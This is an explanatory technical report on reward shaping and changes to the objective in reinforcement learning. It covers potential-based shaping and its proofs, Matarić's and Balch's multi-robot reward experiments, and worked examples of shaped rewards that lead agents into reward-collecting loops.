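# Reward shaping and expected-utility modification: changing the reward function and changing what an agent optimises

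## Reward, return and utility: where a change can be made

Reward shaping and expected-utility modification are two ways of changing how a reinforcement learning agent behaves. Such an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. In reward shaping, a designer adds extra rewards to the ones that define the task, usually so that the agent learns faster. In expected-utility modification, the designer keeps the rewards and changes the quantity that the agent maximises. For example, the agent might maximise its largest single reward instead of the total, weigh bad outcomes more heavily than good ones, or count the rewards that other agents receive.

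"Reward shaping" is a standard term, but "expected-utility modification" is a label this report uses for a group of methods that have separate names in the literature, such as risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, utility-based reinforcement learning and reward aggregation.

### From reward to behaviour

At each step of a reinforcement-learning problem, the agent is in some *state* and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and issues a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent learns by finding a better *policy*, the rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every state.

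*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey of the field, has a small example that contains all the parts. An agent can only move up or down a column of five squares, and a run ends when it reaches the top or bottom square. Stepping onto the bottom square gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

The *return*, written G, is the total reward of one run, usually with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 reduces the later rewards, so that G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner.

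The environment is random, and often the policy is too, so the same policy produces different returns on different runs. Standard reinforcement learning ranks policies by their average return, the *expected return* E[G], which is called the *objective*. Murphy points out that maximising it is an instance of the maximum expected utility principle, the rule from decision theory that one should take the option whose outcomes are worth most on average. The standard case uses a run's return as its utility, but other choices are possible.

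Two *value functions* describe the return an agent can expect under a given policy. V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. In the column example, with γ = 0.9 and an agent that acts as well as possible from every square, moving down from the square next to the goal has a Q-value of 1. Moving down from the middle square has a Q-value of 0.9, because the reward comes one step later. Moving up from the middle square wastes two steps, so its Q-value is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The agent can therefore choose to move down by comparing Q-values, without planning a route. With γ = 1, both moves have a Q-value of 1, so the comparison no longer favours moving down.

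*Q-learning* keeps an estimate of every Q-value. After each step it moves the estimate for the action just taken a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and the agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the parameters of the policy itself in the direction that raises the expected return, so that actions which tend to precede high returns become more likely. Both methods learn only from the rewards received, so anything the designer intended but did not express in those rewards has no effect on what the agent learns.

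### Adding to the reward

Rewards are often scarce. In DoorKey, a grid-world task, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square, and an agent that starts by moving at random may never receive a reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on an 8-by-8 version with a policy-gradient method. The agents succeeded in 2.3% of runs with the task reward alone, and in 97.6% with extra rewards that a language model wrote and then revised based on short trial runs.

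In reward shaping, the designer adds a shaping reward F to the task reward R, trains the agent on R + F, and judges the trained agent by R alone. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, organises the theory around two questions: when the best policy for R + F is still a best policy for R, and when R + F is easier to learn from. Theorists have answered the first question under stated conditions, but they have much less to offer on the second.

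### Changing what the agent maximises

Expected-utility modification leaves R unchanged and replaces E[G]. One version maximises E[U(G)], where the utility function U turns the return of a run into the value that the designer attaches to it. Some risk-sensitive methods use this to make an agent cautious or bold. Another version adds the payoffs of other agents. A third changes how the rewards of a run are combined. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the states and the reward function fixed and replaces the discounted sum with the maximum, the minimum, the mean or a measure that penalises variability. It gives the examples of drug discovery, where the single best compound matters more than the sum over all candidates, and self-driving, where the worst outcome may matter most. It also shows that the sum, the mean and the maximum can favour different paths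 in a toy environment with only three possible paths.

In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) explain why rewriting the rewards can be difficult. Suppose gold nuggets of different sizes lie at different distances from an agent. Picking up a nugget clearly deserves a reward, but it is hard to set the sizes of the rewards so that the agent makes the right trade-off between a small nugget nearby and a large one far away. Vamplew and colleagues propose using rewards to record events in the environment and a separate utility function to represent the user's wishes. An algorithm can then learn policies for several utility functions, and the user can choose among the policies.

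Vamplew and colleagues also observe that the discount factor does not come from the environment. Two agents with different values of γ may well reach different best policies for the same task. On that view, any designer who sets γ makes a choice about utility, even if they don't realise it.

### The same function in two places

A small example without discounting shows why it matters where a change is made. Plan A gives a reward of 1 four times, and Plan B gives a reward of 4 once. The designer then introduces a square root.

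| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 4 | 4 |
| Square root of each reward, then the sum | 4 | 2 |
| Square root of the total | 2 | 2 |

An agent that maximises the sum of its rewards is indifferent between a plan that gives four small rewards and a plan that gives one large reward equal to their sum. Taking the square root of each reward changes the reward function, and the agent then prefers the four small rewards. If we instead take the square root of the sum, we change the objective, but the agent remains indifferent because the two sums are equal.

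This is not an accident of the numbers. A square root on each payment shrinks large payments more than small ones, so it favours plans that spread their reward over many steps. A square root on the total cannot reorder plans whose totals are certain, because a larger total still has a larger square root. It alters choices only where chance comes in. Vamplew and colleagues mark the same distinction in a footnote on discounting, which acts on the reward of each time step, whereas their other utility functions act on the summed return. (Under the maximum, one of the alternatives that Tang and colleagues consider, plan B wins by 4 to 1.)

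### Changing how the agent picks its actions

A designer can also leave the reward and the objective unchanged and intervene when the agent selects an action. In *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) identify three points at which outside information can enter an agent: the reward update, the internal processing and the action selection. Modifying the agent's behaviour directly, for instance by overriding its choices, is called *policy shaping*.

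In one of their examples, from simulated robot soccer, a person gave the defending team two rules before training. A player away from the ball should move towards it, and a player near the ball should kick it. Whenever a rule applied, the agent took the action it recommended; otherwise it chose as usual. The team with the rules did better than a team with no prior knowledge.

The same advice could go into the reward as a bonus for touching the ball. Murphy warns that an agent rewarded for each contact might learn to touch the ball, back off and touch it again repeatedly, without trying to win the game. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, each touch gives 0.1, and γ = 0.99. An agent that touches the ball every second step forever collects a discounted total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 5, while the goal itself adds at most 1. The best policy is now never to score, even though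 the reward for goals is still there.

### Where the change sits and whether it alters the ranking

Describing a change requires saying both where the designer makes it (in the reward, the objective or action selection) and whether it alters the ranking of policies, because neither answer determines the other.

The bonus for touching the ball changes the reward and overturns the ranking. A potential-based bonus also changes the reward but leaves the best policy as it was, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Taking the square root of the total changes the objective but does not reorder plans whose totals are certain. The discount factor is harder to classify. Bignold and colleagues list it beside the learning rate as an internal setting of the agent, but changing it can change which policy is best. The soccer rules change neither the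 reward nor the objective, so the ranking stays the same, but a bad rule that stays in force can hold the agent to a worse policy than it might have found unaided.

Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives an exact test for whether a change to the reward function alters the ranking of policies. For a fixed environment and discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, "S′-redistribution", or some combination of these. S′-redistribution moves reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal chance, rewards of 1 in both states produce the same ranking as 2 in one and 0 in the other. Preserving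 the whole ranking is a stricter standard than policy invariance, which requires only that the set of best policies stay the same.

The effect of changing a reward also depends on the objective. An agent that maximises plain expected return values a payment of 2 or 0, with equal probability, the same as a sure payment of 1. If the agent instead maximises the expected square root of its return, and this payment is all it gets, the sure payment is worth 1 and the gamble about 0.71. Vamplew and colleagues raise a related worry that a shaping bonus that is safe under the ordinary objective may stop being safe once a non-linear utility function is applied to the combined rewards.

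Wang and colleagues studied reward bonuses that a language model wrote in a single attempt, and found two recurring faults. In one, the model's code got the programming interface or the meaning of its fields wrong. They call the other "reward flooding". One of their automatic checks flags a related symptom, in which an agent collects a high average reward (above 0.5) but completes the task in fewer than 20% of runs. They treat this check as a rule of thumb, not as proof. On LavaGap, a task of reaching a goal while avoiding lava, agents with the task reward alone succeeded in 64.4% of runs, and agents with the one-attempt bonus in 38.2%. Results varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs, and a lower success rate does not prove that the bonus changed the agent's goal, since a poor bonus can also simply hinder learning. Wang and colleagues also note that, in theory, even a bonus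 that the agent can collect only once can change which course of action it prefers.

### A current attempt to draw the lines

In an August 2026 review, Bahrpeyma sorts methods that adapt during training into four classes by how they relate to the task reward R. Bahrpeyma devised these classes and notes that they are "not standard terminology".

- C1 is additive shaping. The agent learns from R + F, and R remains part of the signal.
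- C2 is reward replacement. Another reward stands in for R, as when a model trained on people's comparisons of answers supplies the reward for a chatbot, and its developers retrain that model along the way.
- C3 is redistribution or relabelling. Redistribution spreads the return of a run differently over its steps, for example by dividing the score of a whole text among its words. Relabelling changes the goal by which a step counts as a success, for example by treating the place the agent reached as the place it was meant to reach.
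- C4 is guidance outside the reward. The agent receives R unchanged, and the designer acts on its choice of actions, on the learning update or on the selection of training tasks.

The classes matter because theorems about policy invariance apply directly only to C1. A method in C2 or C3 needs its own proof that it preserves the original task.

Any substitute reward can be written as R plus a bonus, so algebraic form alone does not separate C1 from C2. In the four-payments example, taking the square root of each reward is the same as adding F = √R − R, which is 0 for each of plan A's payments and −2 for plan B's. The classes differ in the role of R. Shaping keeps R in the signal, and the designer still judges the agent by it, whereas replacement may leave no separate R to go back to.

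This scheme has no class for expected-utility modification. It fits poorly in C4 beside the soccer rules, which help an agent with the task that R defines, because a new objective changes what counts as doing that task well. The wording of C4 would still cover it, since an agent that maximises E[U(G)], or its largest single reward, receives R unchanged.

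## Matarić's shaped rewards for learning robots

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner taught animals complicated behaviour by first rewarding rough approximations, then only closer and closer ones. A pigeon learning to peck a disc might get food for turning towards it, then for stepping closer, and finally only for a peck.

In her MIT doctoral thesis, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, Matarić (1994) applied the idea to a group of mobile robots that had to collect pucks and carry them home. She published the approach that same year in a conference paper, *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*.

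### The trouble with one delayed reward

Up to four robots shared a small arena. Each had a wheeled base, a gripper, bump and infrared sensors, and a radio, and each learned on its own while the others were learning too. The obvious reward for this task, given for each puck dropped in the home region, makes it hard to tell which earlier actions helped. Before receiving it, a robot may have wandered, dodged two other robots, picked up a puck and wandered again.

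Standard algorithms answer that question by passing credit back from the reward to earlier steps over many runs. Matarić estimated that in practice this takes hundreds of thousands of trials for problems whose state takes up to ten bits to describe, even in a well-behaved environment. Her robots learned in a less predictable one. Their sensors were noisy, and they got in each other's way and changed their behaviour as they learned, so the same choice in the same situation could turn out differently each time.

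She responded by shrinking what the robots had to learn and by rewarding them more often.

### Sixteen conditions and four behaviours

The robots chose among four ready-made behaviours rather than learning motor commands. The behaviours were *safe-wandering* (moving about without collisions), *homing*, *dispersion* (moving away from nearby robots) and *resting*. Matarić also programmed reflexes by hand: a robot always grasped a puck that came between its fingers, dropped it on reaching home, and steered away from obstacles. Obstacle avoidance was built in because learning it by trial and error could wreck the robot.

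Four yes-or-no questions described a robot's situation: whether it was carrying a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether it was night. "Night" was a signal from an internal clock, which gave the robots a cycle of work and rest. The answers could combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways, which Matarić calls *conditions*. With four behaviours available in each condition, a robot had 64 condition-behaviour pairs to evaluate.

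### Rewards for events and for progress

Matarić replaced the single reward with what she calls a *heterogeneous reward function*, a sum of rewards for different events. A robot gained reward when it grasped a puck, dropped one at home, or was at home at the end of the night. It lost reward when it dropped a puck elsewhere or was elsewhere at the end of the night.

That still left long stretches without feedback, so she added *progress estimators*, which reward or penalise the robot while a behaviour is under way. The homing estimator is active only while the robot carries a puck. It rewards the robot for getting nearer to home, penalises it for getting farther away, and gives nothing if the distance stays the same. The avoidance estimator is active only when another robot is near. It rewards the robot when the distance between them grows and penalises it otherwise, so standing still brings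 a penalty. In a later summary, *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, Matarić (1996) calls these functions "partial internal critics".

The estimators are partly meant to reduce the effect of luck. Suppose a robot with a puck is wandering aimlessly and happens to enter the home region. The event reward then credits wandering, and the mistake would show only after many more trials. With the homing estimator, a robot that heads for home receives reward all the way there, so a lucky arrival counts for less. These steady rewards also help to outweigh an occasional false sensor reading.

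The estimators also interrupt any behaviour that makes no progress for a fixed time, and the robot then tries another. Without this, the robot would have no particular reason to stop what it is doing, because almost any behaviour might eventually lead to a reward.

### How a robot learns and chooses

Each robot keeps a table A(c, b), with one entry for every condition c and behaviour b. The learning rule is a plain sum:

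A(c, b) = Σ R(c, t),

where R(c, t) is the reinforcement at time t, and the sum runs over the times when the robot was executing b in condition c. Every entry starts at the same value, 50.

The robot reconsiders its behaviour when a condition changes, the clock switches between day and night, or an estimator detects a lack of progress. It then goes through three steps.

1. It adds the reinforcement to the entry for the current condition and behaviour.
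2. It ends the current behaviour.
3. It picks a behaviour that it has not yet tried in the present condition or, if it has tried them all, the one with the highest entry.

Suppose a robot has just grasped a puck in the daytime, far from home and with no other robot near. It tries dispersion, drifts away from home and loses 3 points, so the entry for dispersion falls to 47. The estimator ends the attempt. The robot next tries homing, gains 8 points on the way and 5 for the delivery, and the entry for homing rises to 63. Once it has also tried wandering and resting, it will keep choosing homing in that condition unless another behaviour's entry becomes higher.

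The rule has no random exploration. Matarić found this unnecessary because punishments and interruptions kept the robots from settling too early on a poor choice. She also tried giving the event rewards and the two estimators different weights, but this made learning neither faster nor more stable.

### The foraging experiment

Matarić scored the robots by how much of a reference policy they had learned. She had worked out this policy by hand from earlier foraging experiments and checked it against alternatives. Under the policy, for example, a robot with a puck goes home, and a robot at home at night rests. She compared three strategies, running twenty 15-minute trials of each.

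| Reward | Learning rule | Does lack of progress end a behaviour? | Share of reference policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck delivery only | Q-learning | No | At most 1/3 |
| Five kinds of event | Summation | No | At least 1/2 |
| Five kinds of event and two progress estimators | Summation | Yes | At least 2/3 |

The ordering is what she predicted, but the comparison between the top two rows changes two things at once. The robots with the delivery reward used Q-learning and the robots with event rewards used summation, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the rewards and how much from the algorithm. Running Q-learning with the event rewards would have helped to settle it. (Summation with the delivery reward alone would be a poor test, since only the behaviour in progress at the moment of delivery would ever get credit.)

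The bottom two rows make a better comparison, because both strategies use summation. But the estimators both reward progress and interrupt behaviours that make none. Matarić says the extra exploration stops the robots from persisting too long in unhelpful behaviours, so some of the improvement may come from a change in action selection rather than from the reward. Testing a version that interrupted stalled behaviours without rewarding progress would separate the two effects.

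The results for individual conditions are some further evidence that the estimators helped. Robots quickly learned what to do while carrying a puck, when the homing estimator applied, even though radio delays often made their position estimates wrong. They took longer to learn how to find pucks, for which there was no estimator, and their preferences there fluctuated at first. But they may have learned this more slowly because finding pucks is harder.

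Agreement with a hand-made policy is also an imperfect measure, since it can count a good choice as an error. When a robot without a puck is near another robot, almost any movement away is useful, and homing and wandering often worked as well as dispersion. Matarić's printed final table for one robot that learned with the estimators agrees with the reference policy in 15 of the 16 conditions. In the remaining condition, the robot is carrying a puck by day, away from home and close to another robot. The reference policy chooses homing, which has a value of 95 in the table, but wandering has 100.

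When three or four robots learned together, learning slowed under all three strategies, most of all under Q-learning. Dispersion was the only behaviour that the robots learned faster with more robots present.

### What the robots maximised

Each entry in the table kept by Matarić's robots records the reward a behaviour has produced so far, whereas Q-learning estimates the reward still to come.

A behaviour's total reward grows with use. If one behaviour has earned 1 point on each of 20 occasions and another has earned 5 points on each of 3, the totals are 20 and 15. The robot prefers the first behaviour, despite its lower average, because it has used that one more often.

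The sum also doesn't account for what a behaviour leads to. In Q-learning, wandering can become valuable because it leads to a puck, which leads to a delivery. Under summation, wandering gets credit only for rewards that arrive during the wandering, such as the one for grasping a puck. Without the grasping reward, wandering would get no credit for finding a puck. The extra rewards here therefore both speed up learning and replace the mechanism other algorithms use to connect an action with its later consequences.

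Matarić gave up that mechanism because other robots interrupted so often that, in terms of the 16 conditions, the sequence of a robot's behaviours had no useful order, and Q-learning could gain nothing from discounting. Her argument depends on that coarse description of the world. A robot that also tracked the positions and habits of the others might find some order, but it would need a far larger table.

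Her method thus changes the reward, the quantity used to rank behaviours, and the rule for ending a behaviour. Modern theorems about reward shaping typically concern agents that maximise expected return, which her robots did not do.

### Would paying for progress be safe for a standard agent?

For an agent that does maximise expected discounted return, Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee covers bonuses of the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where the *potential* Φ assigns a number to each state. Matarić's progress rewards, which are positive when the robot moves nearer home and negative when it moves farther away, are similar. They match this form exactly while the robot is carrying a puck if there is no discounting and the reward is proportional to the distance covered. We can then set Φ to minus the distance from home, so moving from 10 metres to 7 earns a reward of 3, and moving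 back earns −3.

The match is easy to break. Suppose the estimator adds 1 point for each step toward the goal and subtracts 1 for each step away, whatever the step's length. An agent can retreat 3 metres in one stride, losing 1 point, and return in three short steps, gaining 3. It ends where it started with 2 more points, and it can repeat the cycle. Giving approach and retreat unequal point values can have the same effect.

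With discounting, the homing estimator cannot be potential-based. It gives 0 to a robot that stays where it is, whereas a potential-based bonus gives (γ − 1)Φ. For γ below 1, these are equal only if Φ is 0. Since the robot could stay still at any distance from home, Φ would have to be 0 at every distance, and the robot would get no bonus for moving closer.

A shaped reward can fail the test without changing the best policy. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each one-metre step towards home and −1 for each step away, an agent that steps towards home and back forever collects about 0.53 in discounted reward. An agent that walks straight home from 10 metres away collects about 6.5, not counting the reward for delivery. Going home is much the better plan here, but no theorem guarantees this for other rewards and layouts.

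The avoidance estimator fails the test with or without discounting. Without discounting, a potential-based bonus is zero when the distance stays the same, but this estimator gives a penalty. With discounting, a constant penalty for keeping the same distance would require the same potential at every distance, so moving away would bring that same penalty instead of a reward. If the reward for retreating is larger than the penalty for approaching, an agent can gain reward overall by approaching another robot and then backing away.

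Matarić's robots had little chance to discover such tricks. They could choose only among four fixed behaviours, none of which was approaching another robot, and their learning rule did not let them plan a loss now for a later gain. An agent with finer control and a better algorithm would be more likely to discover these tricks.

### Sharing reward between robots

Progress estimators help a robot with its own work, but the thesis had also shown how much the robots hindered each other. Giving way in a crowded arena and telling others where the pucks are would both help the group. A robot that learns only from its own reward has no reason to do either, because sending a message brings it no reward and yielding delays its next delivery.

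Matarić (1997) had four robots learn both habits by sharing reinforcement over the radio. Each robot broadcast its current behaviour and the reinforcement it was receiving to robots within a limited range. When one robot yielded and the other went ahead and reached its goal, the successful robot shared its reward, which reinforced yielding. A robot that announced a find also received part of the benefit when others followed its message and found pucks.

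The broadcasts also let a robot copy the behaviour of a neighbour it observed receiving reward, without having to discover that behaviour alone. This assumes that the same behaviour would earn both robots the same reward, which is plausible when they are in nearly the same place at the same time.

All the robots learned the intended rules in over 90% of trials, after 20 to 25 minutes on average. Matarić reports that this made the group faster at collecting a fixed number of pucks, but gives no figures. The rule for choosing behaviours also gave the robots some help. They took the best-rated behaviour 60% of the time, followed the most recent message 30% of the time, and took a random behaviour 10% of the time, so they had plenty of practice in following messages before they learned that it was worthwhile.

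An earlier version with three robots, which Balch summarises in *Learning Roles* (1997), provides better evidence that the sharing mattered. The reinforcement had three parts: one for progress towards the robot's own goal, one for repeating another robot's behaviour, and one that followed the rewards other robots received. The robots performed best with all three, and their behaviour did not settle down if any part was missing.

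A designer could describe the shared reward as a new objective, under which each robot gives some weight to what its neighbours receive. Matarić added this sharing to the reward signal and limited it to robots close enough to affect each other. Her 1997 paper also describes two six-legged robots that learned to push a box too large for either to bring to the goal alone. The robots pooled their sensor readings and calculated their rewards from them, so both received the same reward apart from noise. They learned the desired policy in over 85% of trials, after 7.3 minutes on average.

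### Local, global and shaped rewards in teams

Matarić's foraging experiment had changed the reward and the algorithm together. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (1999), Balch trained every team with Q-learning and varied only the reward. Teams of one to eight simulated robots collected red and blue objects and sorted them into two bins. The *local* reward went only to the robot that delivered an object, while the *global* reward went to every robot whenever any of them made a delivery. The *shaped* reward followed Matarić's in rewarding a robot for picking up an object and for carrying it towards the bin. Balch left out the avoidance estimator because the robots' ready-made behaviours already kept them apart.

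Teams with the shaped reward settled on a stable policy soonest, but by the end of training they collected no more than teams with the local reward. Both did about as well as the best team that Balch had programmed by hand. Teams with the global reward did worse. Under the global reward, each delivery by one robot in a team of eight also rewards the seven others, whatever they were doing.

The advantage of shaping remained when every team used Q-learning, which supports Matarić's claim that shaping speeds up learning. But robots can learn to forage without it, as Balch's did with a delayed reward. His robots had 300 simulated trials of ten minutes each, or 50 hours, while Matarić's had 15 minutes in a real arena. Balch concluded that a plain reward for performance is generally preferable because it builds in fewer of the programmer's assumptions, and that shaping is worth considering when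 learning must be quick.

Balch tested learned policies on real robots too, though only with the local reward. A single robot delivered an average of 0.2 objects in ten minutes before training and 8.4 after. Two robots together delivered an average of 0.4 before training and 14.6 after.

The choice of reward also affected how much the robots' behaviour differed. Balch measured this with *social entropy*, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the team in behavioural group i. It is 0 for four identical robots and 2 for four robots that all behave differently. For foraging, he used an extended version that also accounts for the size of the differences. Global rewards produced the most varied teams, and shaped rewards nearly always produced the least varied. Balch's explanation is that shaped rewards give every robot the same detailed guidance, so they tend to learn the same solution. In foraging,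 the more varied teams collected less.

Soccer gave the opposite result. In *Learning Roles*, Balch trained teams of four simulated players against a fixed opponent. Under the local reward, the player nearest the ball received a reward when its team scored and a penalty when the other team scored. All ten teams trained this way developed four identical forwards and lost by an average of 4 goals to 6. Under the global reward, where all four players shared each reward and penalty, the teams developed forwards, goalkeepers and players in between, and won by 6 to 4. The local reward gave players no reason to defend, because a goalkeeper would receive penalties but hardly ever a reward.

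Balch suggests that the tasks explain the difference, since one robot can forage alone but soccer requires a team. A reward that encourages all the robots to do the same thing is then useful in foraging and harmful in soccer.

Changing the objective, rather than the reward, can also help robots divide up their work. *The Necessity of Average Rewards in Cooperative Multirobot Learning* (2002) reports that when robots shared the subtasks of a mission, Q-learning with discounted rewards failed to produce a purposeful division of labour, and learning based on average reward did better. The change may matter most for a robot that contributes early in the mission but is rewarded only after the others have finished their part.

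## Potential-based shaping: a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal 1,000 metres away, so it had to learn to balance and steer at the same time. Like Matarić, they rewarded progress towards the goal, but at first they left out her penalty for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the half of each circle where it approached the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

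A year later, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traced this and other well-known "bugs" in shaping to the form of the bonus and identified a form that avoids them.

### The bicycle problem in a corridor

A corridor with three squares, S0, S1 and the goal, is enough to reproduce the bicycle's behaviour. The agent starts at S0 and can step forwards or backwards. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

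| | Walk to the goal | Step between S0 and S1 forever |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 9 | 0 |
| Bonus of 3 for each step from S0 to S1 | 12 | 15.8 |
| Potential of 3 at S1, 0 elsewhere | 9 | 0 |

Without the bonus, the reward of 10 arrives on the second step, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the start. A bonus of 3 for each step from S0 to S1 raises the value of going straight to the goal to 12. But an agent that keeps turning back at S1 collects the bonus on every second step, for a total of 3 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 15.8, so the best policy is now never to reach the goal.

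The last row uses a potential-based bonus, γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). Stepping from S0 to S1 gives a bonus of 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. Leaving S1 gives a bonus of −3, whether the agent goes back to S0 or on to the goal. Discounted by one step, that −3 is worth −2.7, which exactly cancels the bonus for entering S1. Looping therefore earns nothing, and walking to the goal is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9, the same as without shaping.

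### The theorem

The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell concerns problems with a finite number of states and actions. The designer chooses any potential Φ and adds

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Every policy that is optimal for R + F is then optimal for R, and every policy that is optimal for R is optimal for R + F.

The theorem requires a discount factor γ below 1, or an extra assumption if γ = 1. The assumption is that, whatever policy the agent follows, it is certain to reach a final state that it cannot leave and that gives no further reward. Otherwise the undiscounted total reward could grow without limit, and there would be no sound way to compare policies.

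The theorem holds even when Φ is misleading. A potential that rises as the agent moves away from the goal still leaves the best policy unchanged, though it may make that policy much harder to learn.

Conversely, any bonus that is not potential-based changes the best policy for some environment and task reward.

### Two proofs that the bonus is safe

One proof adds up the bonuses along a single run. Over three steps, the discounted total is

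[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states in between appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the run continues forever and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot change because it does not choose its starting state.

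A loop can earn a bonus, as Bahrpeyma points out. Suppose S0 and S1 both have a potential of −10 and the goal has a potential of 0. Every step between S0 and S1 then earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, so an agent that loops forever collects a total discounted bonus of 10. An agent that walks from S0 through S1 to the goal earns 1 on the first step and 10 on the second, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Every other course of action also earns 10, so the agent gains nothing by choosing the loop.

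The other proof works with Q-values. The optimal Q-values for the task reward satisfy the *Bellman equation*, in which E stands for the average over possible next states:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the bonus F. The equation is therefore the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q − Φ in the place of the Q-values. With γ below 1 that equation has only one solution, so the optimal Q-values with shaping are

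Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so their order stays the same. At S1 in the corridor, stepping forwards is worth 10 and stepping back is worth 8.1. With Φ(S1) = 3, these become 7 and 5.1.

The same identity holds for the values of any fixed policy, not just the best one. A policy that is half a point worse than the best with shaping is therefore also half a point worse without it. This is useful because training often ends with a policy that is good but not optimal.

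### What "necessary" means

The easiest way to prove the converse is to start by working out from the bonus what its potential would have to be. Let E be the state in which runs end, and set Φ(E) = 0. If F is potential-based, the bonus for the last step of a run, from s to E, must be −Φ(s). So the only candidate for the potential is Φ(s) = −F(s, E).

If F is not potential-based, this candidate fails for some pair of states s and s′. Now imagine an environment in which an agent at s can go to E directly or by way of s′. The direct route earns a bonus of −Φ(s), and the detour earns F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′). The detour's advantage is

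F(s, s′) − [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)],

which is not zero, because the candidate fails for this pair. The bonus therefore favours one of the routes. A task reward that makes the other route better by a smaller amount completes the proof, since the agent will choose the wrong one.

As with Matarić's progress rewards, a bonus that is not potential-based can still be harmless in a particular task. If the bonus for stepping from S0 to S1 is 2 instead of 3, looping is worth about 10.5 and walking to the goal is worth 11, so the agent still walks to the goal. But suppose a door also leads straight from S0 to the goal. Under the task reward alone, the door is worth 10 and the route through S1 is worth 9. The same bonus raises the route through S1 to 11, and the agent stops using the door.

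A designer who wants a guarantee without knowing how the environment works therefore needs a potential. The abstract of the 1999 paper qualifies this with "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP", where MDP (Markov decision process) is the formal name for this kind of problem. A designer who knows the transition probabilities has more freedom. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a bonus whose expected size is the same for every action in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. But checking a bonus against a particular task requires knowing a lot about which actions are best there, and designers usually use shaping because they don't know this.

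The converse also applies only to bonuses that depend on the current step. Bahrpeyma describes Generalized Reward Matching, a method that works only for tasks that end and lets the bonus depend on the whole history of a run. The designer may give almost any bonus, provided that later corrections cancel all of it before the run ends. Each correction may use only bonuses that the agent has already received, and it must make up for discounting. With γ = 0.9, cancelling a bonus of 3 one step later requires a penalty of 3 / 0.9, or about 3.33.

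### Where the run stops

The telescoping proof left a remainder, γᵀΦ(s_T), which goes to zero if the run continues forever. Most training runs stop, and the remainder can then change which policy is best.

Grześ shows this with an agent that must choose between two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent's current state has a potential of 0, so with shaping, entering the first state earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the state with a reward of 0.

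This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the agent stays in the final state and keeps receiving the bonus there. With γ = 0.9, the agent gets a bonus of 900 for entering the worthless state and a penalty of 100 for each further step in it. Discounted to the moment of entry, those penalties total exactly 900, but the agent never receives them if the simulator ends the run on arrival.

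The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a run ends. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last step's bonus to zero, but this does not help, because the same misleading difference in potential can occur one step earlier. Giving all goals the same non-zero potential is also safe if γ = 1 and every run ends in a goal state. This is unsafe with discounting, because the remainder then depends on how long the run lasted.

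The rule can give a larger immediate bonus for dying than for moving towards the goal. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses a navigation task with lava, in which the potential is the negative of the distance to the goal, scaled so that the starting square has −1. Lava ends the run, so its potential must be 0. An agent halfway to the goal therefore earns an immediate bonus of 0.5 for stepping into lava, but at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over the whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to 1 whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, so only the task reward makes dying worse.

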